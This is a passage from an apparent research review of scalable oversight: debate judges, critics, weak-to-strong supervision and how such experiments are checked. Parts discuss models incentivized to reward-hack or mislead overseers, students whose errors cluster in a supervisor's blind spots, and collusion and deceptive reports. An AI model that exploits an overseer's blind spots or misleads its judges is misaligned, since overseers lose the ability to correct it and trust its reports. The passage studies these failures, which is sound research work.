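Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak a judge to reveal much about the protocols. Gemini Pro 1.5 was too strong to be informative, since it was judging debates between copies of itself. For the two judges of intermediate strength, Kenton and colleagues found a small benefit or none. The benefit for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because it is the only favorable result among four comparisons.

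They also let the stronger model choose which answer to argue for, and it chose correctly on 84% of the questions in these five tasks. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second model argued for the other answer, judges noticed the stronger model's mistakes much more often but also rejected more of its correct answers. The weaker judges were less accurate overall than in open consultancy.

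Even a capable judge can fail to use a debater's good arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The team suspected that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

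### Debate as a source of reward

A judge that can't pick the right answer might still be useful for training if it can tell whether a stronger model's answer is correct, because its verdicts could then serve as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with newer models and harder tasks, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests or an exact solution determined which answers were correct.

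In this version of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a second copy of the same model, states whether it agrees and why. Both then argue their case. A smaller or older model reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is open consultancy, which has no critic.

Because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts every solution, the study uses macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. For the solutions a judge labels correct, precision is the share that really are correct, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that it found. F1 combines the two:

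F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything gets 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

The table shows how often each model solved the tasks by itself, in per cent, and how many macro-F1 points debate added over open consultancy.

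| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

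Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, cutting the share of wrong solutions they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gains for the other two were indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points. One of those two was Qwen3-4B, the only judge of the size that most small-budget replications use.

To explain this pattern, Elasky and colleagues point to the gap between how well the critic judges solutions and how well the judge does after seeing only the solution. The judge's ability to solve problems doesn't explain it. The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three pairs where debate helped. It led Qwen3-4B by only 0.7 points and was slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B, so those two judges had little or nothing to gain from adopting its verdicts.

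Those two judges also checked solutions less often when they had a critic. In transcripts where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both tended to summarize what the critic had said, while the three judges that benefited kept checking. Both explanations fit the same two failures, and five pairs are too few to tell which matters more.

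Elasky and colleagues then kept the debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models and changed only the judge. They tried a stronger judge, and a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own counterexamples. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
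| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The debate scores barely change, but the gain from debate shrinks because the judge scores higher without a critic. In the last row, the gain is no longer statistically significant. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge reject too many correct solutions when it saw only one side. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, though, partly because that judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

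The steady debate scores suggest that the critic determines the result. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdicts as rewards with about the same accuracy. That is fine if the critic is trustworthy, but the critic is a copy of the strong model that needs oversight, and it was not asked to mislead in this experiment. Advice from a strong model improved the weak judge's labels, but the study leaves open whether the judge could resist bad advice.

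A single statement from the critic worked as well as the full exchange, and the judges that benefited gave the same verdict in both versions 94–99% of the time. More argument from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit as the critic. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not significantly help one judge and lowered the other's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

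An experiment like this also depends on an accurate answer key. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to make judges far worse. They accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series that included both its start and end dates, which gives 10 days for January 1 to 10, but the test required nine. The debaters produced 10 and the judge accepted it, which counted as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

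### A simulated user with a goal

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave the overseer a goal of its own, unlike the judges above. They simulated a person who wants a website but can't write the specification. They used language models to write detailed requirements for real websites, then gave these to DeepSeek-R1 and told it to act as a non-expert user. The assistant saw only a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform, and had to write a requirements document.

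The method breaks the job into a tree of smaller topics, such as the rules for displaying content. For each topic, the assistant asks questions that the user answers by choosing or ranking options, or by saying "don't care" or "don't know". The assistant then summarizes the user's preferences, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and moves on to the next topic. Another model checks what share of the hidden requirements the final document satisfies. The table gives that share for 37 websites.

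| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Structured questions did best with all three models. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and is measured against free conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, structured questions improved the score by 19% for Gemini and about 4% for Claude. The GPT-5 figures are hard to reconcile, because the overall score improved by 0.17 over free conversation while none of the document's five parts improved by more than 0.13.

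In this design, the assistant can't do well without learning what the user wants, a problem that multiple-choice tests leave out. But the simulated user is a strong reasoning model with a complete list of the requirements used for scoring. Each question gives the assistant another chance to learn part of that list, so we should expect scores to rise with the number of questions. Real people often haven't decided what they want, and may choose differently once they see the options.

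Zhou and colleagues also tried the method with one hired non-expert on 10 cases. As with the simulated user, the document matched the requirements better as the conversation went on. But the participant, like the simulated user, had been given the requirements, so this tests whether a person can answer the questions, not whether the questions help people work out what they want.

The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask better questions. In one version, the reward came only from the simulated user, and the model lost reward each time the user answered "don't care". In another, the model also earned reward for satisfying the hidden requirements, which requires an evaluator who knows them. The training covered only the first two parts of the document. The table shows the results when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document.

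| Training | Two trained parts (average) | Three untrained parts (average) | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| User's reactions only | 0.609 | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| User's reactions and hidden requirements | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.559 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the first reward as a weak-to-strong effect, meaning that a non-expert's reactions are enough to improve a stronger system. The reward helped on the trained parts, but the overall gain was under one percentage point and the untrained parts got slightly worse. When GPT-5 wrote the document, the untrained parts improved by about a point. A model could also avoid "don't care" answers by sticking to topics everyone has an opinion on, even if they matter little for the specification.

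### Programs as overseers in CodeNames

DeepSeek-R1 was only acting as a non-expert, so nobody knows exactly what it missed, whereas a program can have a precisely defined weakness. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (Yoav, Juan V and colleagues, 2025) used programs to oversee Llama 2 7B as it learned a simplified version of the party game CodeNames.

Each game has six good words and four bad ones. Llama gives a one-word clue. The guesser is a fixed program that ranks the words by how similar they are in meaning to the clue, then picks them in that order until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words picked before that. Suppose the good words include "ship", "wave" and "salt", the bad words include "beach", and the clue is "sea". If the guesser ranks them ship, wave, beach, salt, the clue scores 2.

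The overseer is a short Python program that can only query which of two words is closer to the clue. The experiment compares three ways of using the program to reward Llama.

- **Direct scoring:** the overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue, then counts how many good words are closer still. Finding the closest of four bad words takes three comparisons and checking six good words takes six more, for a total of about nine.
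- **Consultancy:** Llama also lists the good words it expects the guesser to pick. The overseer only has to check whether those targets beat the bad words, and can ignore the other good words.
- **Critiques:** a second model, trained alongside the first, looks for mistakes in the list. It might object that the guesser will pick "beach" before "salt". The overseer checks three such objections and accepts the list if none is valid, so it never has to search through the bad words.

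The programmed flaws correspond to these steps. An overseer that skips good words gives wrong scores under direct scoring but not in consultancy, where Llama points out the words that matter. An overseer that overlooks some of the bad words still fails in consultancy, but not with critiques, because the critic names the bad word. Neither method helps an overseer that misjudges how similar two words are, because every method depends on that judgment.

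As Yoav and colleagues acknowledge, the code determined which flaws each method covered. If an overseer never performs a step, a flaw in that step can't affect the reward. They confirmed this by starting the redundant training runs and stopping them once the first few training steps matched those with a flawless overseer. This result follows from the design and isn't evidence about human mistakes. Training could, however, show how well Llama learns from the simpler verdicts. The table gives the results with a flawless overseer.

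| Method | Comparisons per clue | Training steps | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 8.96 | 336 | about 3.3 |
| Consultancy | 4.52 | 672 | about 3.1 |
| Critiques | 2.25 | 672 | about 2.95 |

The methods received unequal amounts of training. Direct scoring produced the best clues in half as many steps, and each step with critiques took about twice as much computing as one with consultancy because there were two models to train. Consultancy halved the comparisons per clue but needed twice as many clues, so the overseer did about as much total work as in direct scoring, and the score was slightly lower. Critiques required half as much work from the overseer. None of the runs seemed to have fully converged, so longer training could change the ranking.

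This method should spare the overseer more work in larger games. With 12 good and 8 bad words, direct scoring would take 19 comparisons, while the overseer would still have three objections to check. No one has tested whether Llama would learn as well from three checks in a larger game.

Models learned more slowly with the assisted methods partly because these methods give less information. Direct scoring returns a number, while the other two return a yes or no for the whole list. Yoav and colleagues first tried giving Llama one point per target if the overseer accepted the list and nothing otherwise. A model that is certain of three targets would then lower its expected reward from 3 to 2.8 by adding a fourth that has a 70% chance of being right. The models learned to aim for a single word. The team had to replace this reward with one that rises exponentially with the number of targets,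 and adjust it during training.

In further runs with an added incentive to mislead the overseer, consultancy and critiques were harder to exploit than direct scoring.

### Choosing an overseer

A program is the better overseer for testing how a method handles a particular, known weakness. It takes almost no compute to run and makes the same mistake every time. A language model is more suitable when the overseer has to read arguments, but then the experimenter has to find out how weak it is.

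A sandwiching experiment should first measure how well the candidate overseer judges the strong model's answers without help. Its score on solving the same problems is a poor substitute. Qwen3-4B solved far fewer programming problems than the model it was judging, but a critic barely improved its verdicts. If the candidate judges answers about as well as the critic does, either it doesn't need help or the critic isn't good enough to provide any.

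A model's ability varies by subject, so it may be weak enough to be the overseer on some datasets but not on others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues built the FindTheFlaws datasets for this kind of experiment. The datasets contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed. Models that do poorly on one of these datasets can judge models that do well on it. The detailed markings also let a researcher check whether a judge found the actual error or rejected a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

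The candidate must also be able to give usable verdicts. When Elasky and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-4B as a judge, it got stuck repeating text so often that they discarded its results. Counting unusable verdicts separately keeps such failures from being mistaken for evidence against a method.

The last thing to check is how the overseer responds to bad help. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier experiment accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The speaker's team later trained a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate. With that judge, debate was the only method in which a stronger debater led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

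An experimenter can check for a credulous judge before the main experiment by giving it deliberately bad help. Bad critiques similarly helped to show what weak critics contributed to a strong model's revisions. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone and the critic is right 85% of the time. A judge that copies the critic will score 85%, which looks like a success. If the experimenter makes the critic argue for the opposite of each of its verdicts, the same judge will score 15%. A judge that ignores the critic will score 60% both times. A useful overseer scores well above 60% with the honest critic and doesn't fall far below 60% with the dishonest one.

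These checks apply to one oversight method at a time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that existing debate experiments don't generalize to other methods, and proposes comparing methods by how much each one favors honest models over deceptive ones. A judge that handles a critic's objections well may still be poor at asking its own questions, which text-curie-001 had to do, so the judge needs to be tested again when the method changes.

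## How closely the small experiments match the original oversight problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiments differ from future human oversight of superhuman models. Future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's student models imitate a weak model's errors, and many test tasks may already appear in the student models' pretraining data. Both differences probably make oversight look easier than it will be, and replications with small models share them.

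### Easily imitated errors

Human text contains a lot of information about what people believe and the mistakes they make. A superhuman model pretrained on such text and then trained on human labels might learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its best answer. Student models in weak-to-strong experiments have had no comparable training in predicting small language models, so they are less likely to fail in this way. Their PGR may therefore be higher than a superhuman model would achieve with human labels.

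Burns and colleagues measured imitation as the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Under naive fine-tuning, this share was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also found that larger students agreed less with their weak supervisors.

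A small student therefore reduces this bias somewhat, though probably because it knows fewer of the correct answers, not because it predicts its supervisor well. The trend with size is not a reliable way to predict how larger models will behave. In these experiments, larger students imitate errors less, but a model trained on human text would probably get better at predicting people as it grew. Extrapolating from rising PGR could miss the point at which the trend reverses.

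Burns and colleagues controlled how easily a student could copy its supervisor's errors by training both as linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's activations for SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. Students improved little on their supervisors. The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out.

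In another test on the language datasets, the team put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. Stating the supervisor's verdict in every prompt nearly eliminated PGR under naive fine-tuning. The log-confidence loss did little better, with an average PGR of about 0.05 compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although it still helped on several datasets. Much of the success of this loss therefore seems to depend on errors that are hard to copy.

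These tests are easy to repeat with open models because they change only the labels or the prompts. A more realistic test would first teach the student to predict its supervisor's answers. An experimenter could continue the student's pretraining on text that quotes the supervisor's answers to other questions, then run the usual experiment with and without this step. If PGR were lower with the extra pretraining, the original result depended partly on the student being unfamiliar with its supervisor.

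Another option is to use labels from real people, such as the third-graders Burns and colleagues suggest. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test with adults, who judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model given correct examples reached 80%. When the examples had the annotators' labels instead, the model scored below 80%. Only 53.8% of those labels were correct, which is close to guessing. They therefore contained little information to learn from, so the lower score doesn't show that the model imitated human errors.

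### Pretraining leakage and the vision test

Simple science questions like those in SciQ almost certainly appear in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form, and the data also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues call this overlap pretraining leakage. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may instead be latent, meaning that the model learned it without any human statement of it in the training data, which could make it harder to elicit.

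Leakage can raise PGR because the weak labels then only have to elicit answers that were already in the student's pretraining data. If the answers were also in the supervisor's pretraining data, the supervisor's score rises too and the performance gap narrows, so the effect on PGR for a particular dataset is hard to predict.

A smaller student retains fewer of the rare facts in its training text, which should reduce the bias. But developers now train small models on far more text than before, and SciQ has been public since 2017 and BoolQ since 2019, so a recent 8-billion-parameter student may have been trained on more of the test material than a much larger model from a few years earlier.

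In the vision test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise two students, ResNet-50 and the more capable ViT-B/8. Both students had learned from images alone, through a method called DINO, and had never seen a class label, which removes the most direct form of leakage. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

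| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a student that has already seen people apply the labels. The more capable student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Two students are too few to establish a trend.

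The experiment doesn't address the imitation problem, because each student trained only a final linear layer, which may be unable to copy many of AlexNet's mistakes. People also chose ImageNet's photographs to fit its classes, and DINO learned from photographs in the same collection. When other researchers had AlexNet label images from unfamiliar sources, PGR fell almost to zero.

For language, the most practical test uses models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo. An experimenter can search that data for passages that resemble the test questions, then compare PGR on questions with and without a close match. Yao and colleagues found that students begin to beat their supervisors as pretraining progresses, but the checkpoints don't show whether this comes from general learning or from text that resembles the test. Writing new questions is of limited help, because a new question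 can still ask about a fact that appears many times in the training data.

Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, this check matters most for methods that elicit a student's knowledge through examples in the prompt.

### Choosing a method without the answers

A real overseer would also lack the correct answers that experimenters use to decide which methods work. The most familiar example is using those answers to choose when to stop training. On the language datasets, when the gap between the models was large, this raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with using the weak labels to choose. With the log-confidence loss, the difference was only about 0.05. Reporting this difference for a new method would show how much its success depends on information an overseer wouldn't have.

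Whether a student outperforms its supervisor can depend on when its training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes one setting with abundant training data, where its proof guarantees success only if the student stops early. In the paper's experiments, students that trained longer often fell to their supervisor's accuracy or below it.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a way to choose when to stop training without held-out data, by tracking how the model's predictions on its training examples change. The method is meant for noisy labels in general. A weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that a student can learn, so the method would need testing on weak labels to see whether those changes still indicate the right time to stop.

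According to a theorem in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), an overseer can't identify which weak model will help the student most from the agreement between each model's labels and the student's own answers alone.

Familiar datasets can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels, or only labels from easier tasks, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They changed the data in three ways that a real overseer might not notice or be able to fix:

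- They added a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, such as a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a math problem.
- They made the training data lopsided, for example with 99% or 100% harmless computer scripts when the task was to detect malicious ones.
- They mixed in political claims that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would become less confident.

No technique did reliably well on any of these challenges. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Any weak-to-strong method that trains a student to favor its own predictions runs the same risk, because the student may fall back on whatever distinction is most salient.

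Even these disappointing scores may be slightly too high. Some of the methods find a direction in the model's activations without determining which end means "true", and Canavan and colleagues picked the end that scored better against the correct answers. They also chose which layer to read based on how well one method did on the unmodified math problems.

Real overseers will have some tasks that people can check. They can develop a method on those tasks, then apply it with every setting unchanged to tasks that people can't check.

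### Good behavior only where the supervisor can check

An average score doesn't show where a student's remaining errors fall, and errors do more harm where the supervisor can't recognize them. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of where errors fall. They used a weak model's labels to train students to prefer harmless responses, and added a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. They then checked which harmlessness judgments the students got wrong as a result.

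The first experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters). Later experiments added Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B. In one version of the conflict, training rewarded the student for leaning further towards a harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses.

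Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.75. Their deception score is

deception score = new errors on questions that the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't / all new errors

A question counts as a new error if the student gets it right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are questions that only the strong model can answer, the score is 0.3.

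In the reward-modeling experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose with the gap in ability between supervisor and student. Part of that rise is automatic, because a more capable student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. But with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such questions in the test.

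Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students can detect what their supervisors don't know and sacrifice accuracy there. A simpler explanation is that a supervisor's labels have less influence on the student where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose a student gives the harmless response a probability of 0.5. A weak label of 0.9 pushes this up with a strength of 0.4, but an unsure label of 0.55 pushes it up with a strength of only 0.05. If the conflicting goal pushes it down with a strength of 0.1, that goal outweighs only the unsure label. The new errors are then concentrated where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student can't detect where that is.

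This explanation also fits the failure of one attempted remedy. The team trained students only on examples that the supervisor labeled correctly and with high confidence, but this did not reduce the deception score. The filter removes the supervisor's mistakes but leaves almost nothing in the training data to oppose the conflicting goal on questions the supervisor doesn't understand. The training data also needs correct answers to those questions. Passing the labels through a medium-sized model did lower the scores somewhat.

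The team ran each experiment only once because of the cost. They also found errors in the supervisor's blind spots even when there was no conflicting goal, but considered this result ambiguous because weak labels are wrong more often there. The study is therefore weak evidence that students deceive, but better evidence that a supervisor that checks only the cases it understands can miss many of the failures a conflicting goal causes.

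In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) followed up with Llama models and no deliberate conflict. They measured the share of a student's errors in which the student was confidently wrong (giving the better response a probability below 0.25) while the supervisor was unsure (giving it between 0.25 and 0.75). They trained supervisors and students on two preference datasets, using either supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or reinforcement learning.

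| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

For every supervisor, the share was higher when the student trained with reinforcement learning. The kind of supervisor that was worse for those students varied by dataset. Osooli and colleagues propose the spread of the student's confidence as a warning sign, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share across the eight settings. But some of that correlation follows from how the share is defined. In the setting with the lowest share, the standard deviation of the student's confidence was only about 0.12, so the student could rarely have been confident enough for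 an error to count. The team treats the results as exploratory.

Neither study observed a model taking actions. *When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer by having a weaker model trained for honesty supervise a stronger model's own outputs. It then tests the stronger model, alone and in groups of agents, for misaligned actions and deceptive reports.

### What small models can and can't stand in for

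The main argument for small models is that failed experiments waste little time or compute. An experimenter can try an idea in hours, repeat it with new seeds and give the code to someone who doubts the result. Burns and colleagues also often tried ideas first by training a linear layer on a frozen model, which was much faster than fine-tuning and showed similar trends.

Experiments on small models can also refute general claims. One 8-billion-parameter model that follows a fictional character's opinion is a counterexample to the claim that a method finds the truth whatever else is in the data. A failure is weaker evidence against a method that depends on abilities small models lack, as EleutherAI cautioned about its own negative results.

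Success on small models can also mislead, because a method may exploit something about them that larger models don't share. Anthropic's trial of the EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 may be an example. But the method from Wen and colleagues' unsupervised elicitation study did carry over to the same model. They searched for a set of labels that a model could predict from one another and that didn't contradict each other, then trained the model on those labels. On questions about common misconceptions, this did moderately worse than training on correct labels for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but about equally well for a 70-billion-parameter one.

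The team then used this method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a chat assistant on the resulting reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. In this case, the method worked better than the results from the smallest model had suggested.

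The same study shows why some supervision is still necessary. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model couldn't infer this criterion without supervision.

A small model also differs from the human overseer it replaces. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so it may share more errors with the student than a person would, and it may rely on misleading clues that no person would use. People can err by deferring to an answer they have just read, which can't happen to a supervisor that never sees the student's output. A person can also explain in words what they want, or decline to judge what they don't understand, whereas the supervisor in OpenAI's design has to label every example.

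### A checklist for judging a replication

Each of these checks addresses a different way that a good PGR can be misleading. Most fit the budget of a small replication, and only the last requires much more computing power. A replication can skip some of them and still be useful, as long as its conclusions don't depend on the skipped checks.

| Check | How to do it | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
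| Unfamiliar task | Use a task whose answers the student is unlikely to have read, or search its public training data for them | The student recalls leaked answers, and the result doesn't carry over to latent knowledge |
| Easily imitated errors | Give the labels a simple pattern of errors, or state the supervisor's verdict in the prompt | The method works only because the student can't predict its supervisor |
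| Selection without correct answers | Fix the settings in advance, or choose them using weak labels alone | The gain comes from tuning against answers that a real overseer wouldn't have |
| Second model family | Repeat the experiment with a supervisor and student from other developers | The gain depends on a quirk of one pair of models |
| New datasets | Score the finished method once on data that played no part in its development | The method has overfitted to one test set or exploits a clue in the original data |
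| Larger model | Repeat the experiment with a much more capable student | The method relies on something that larger models lack |
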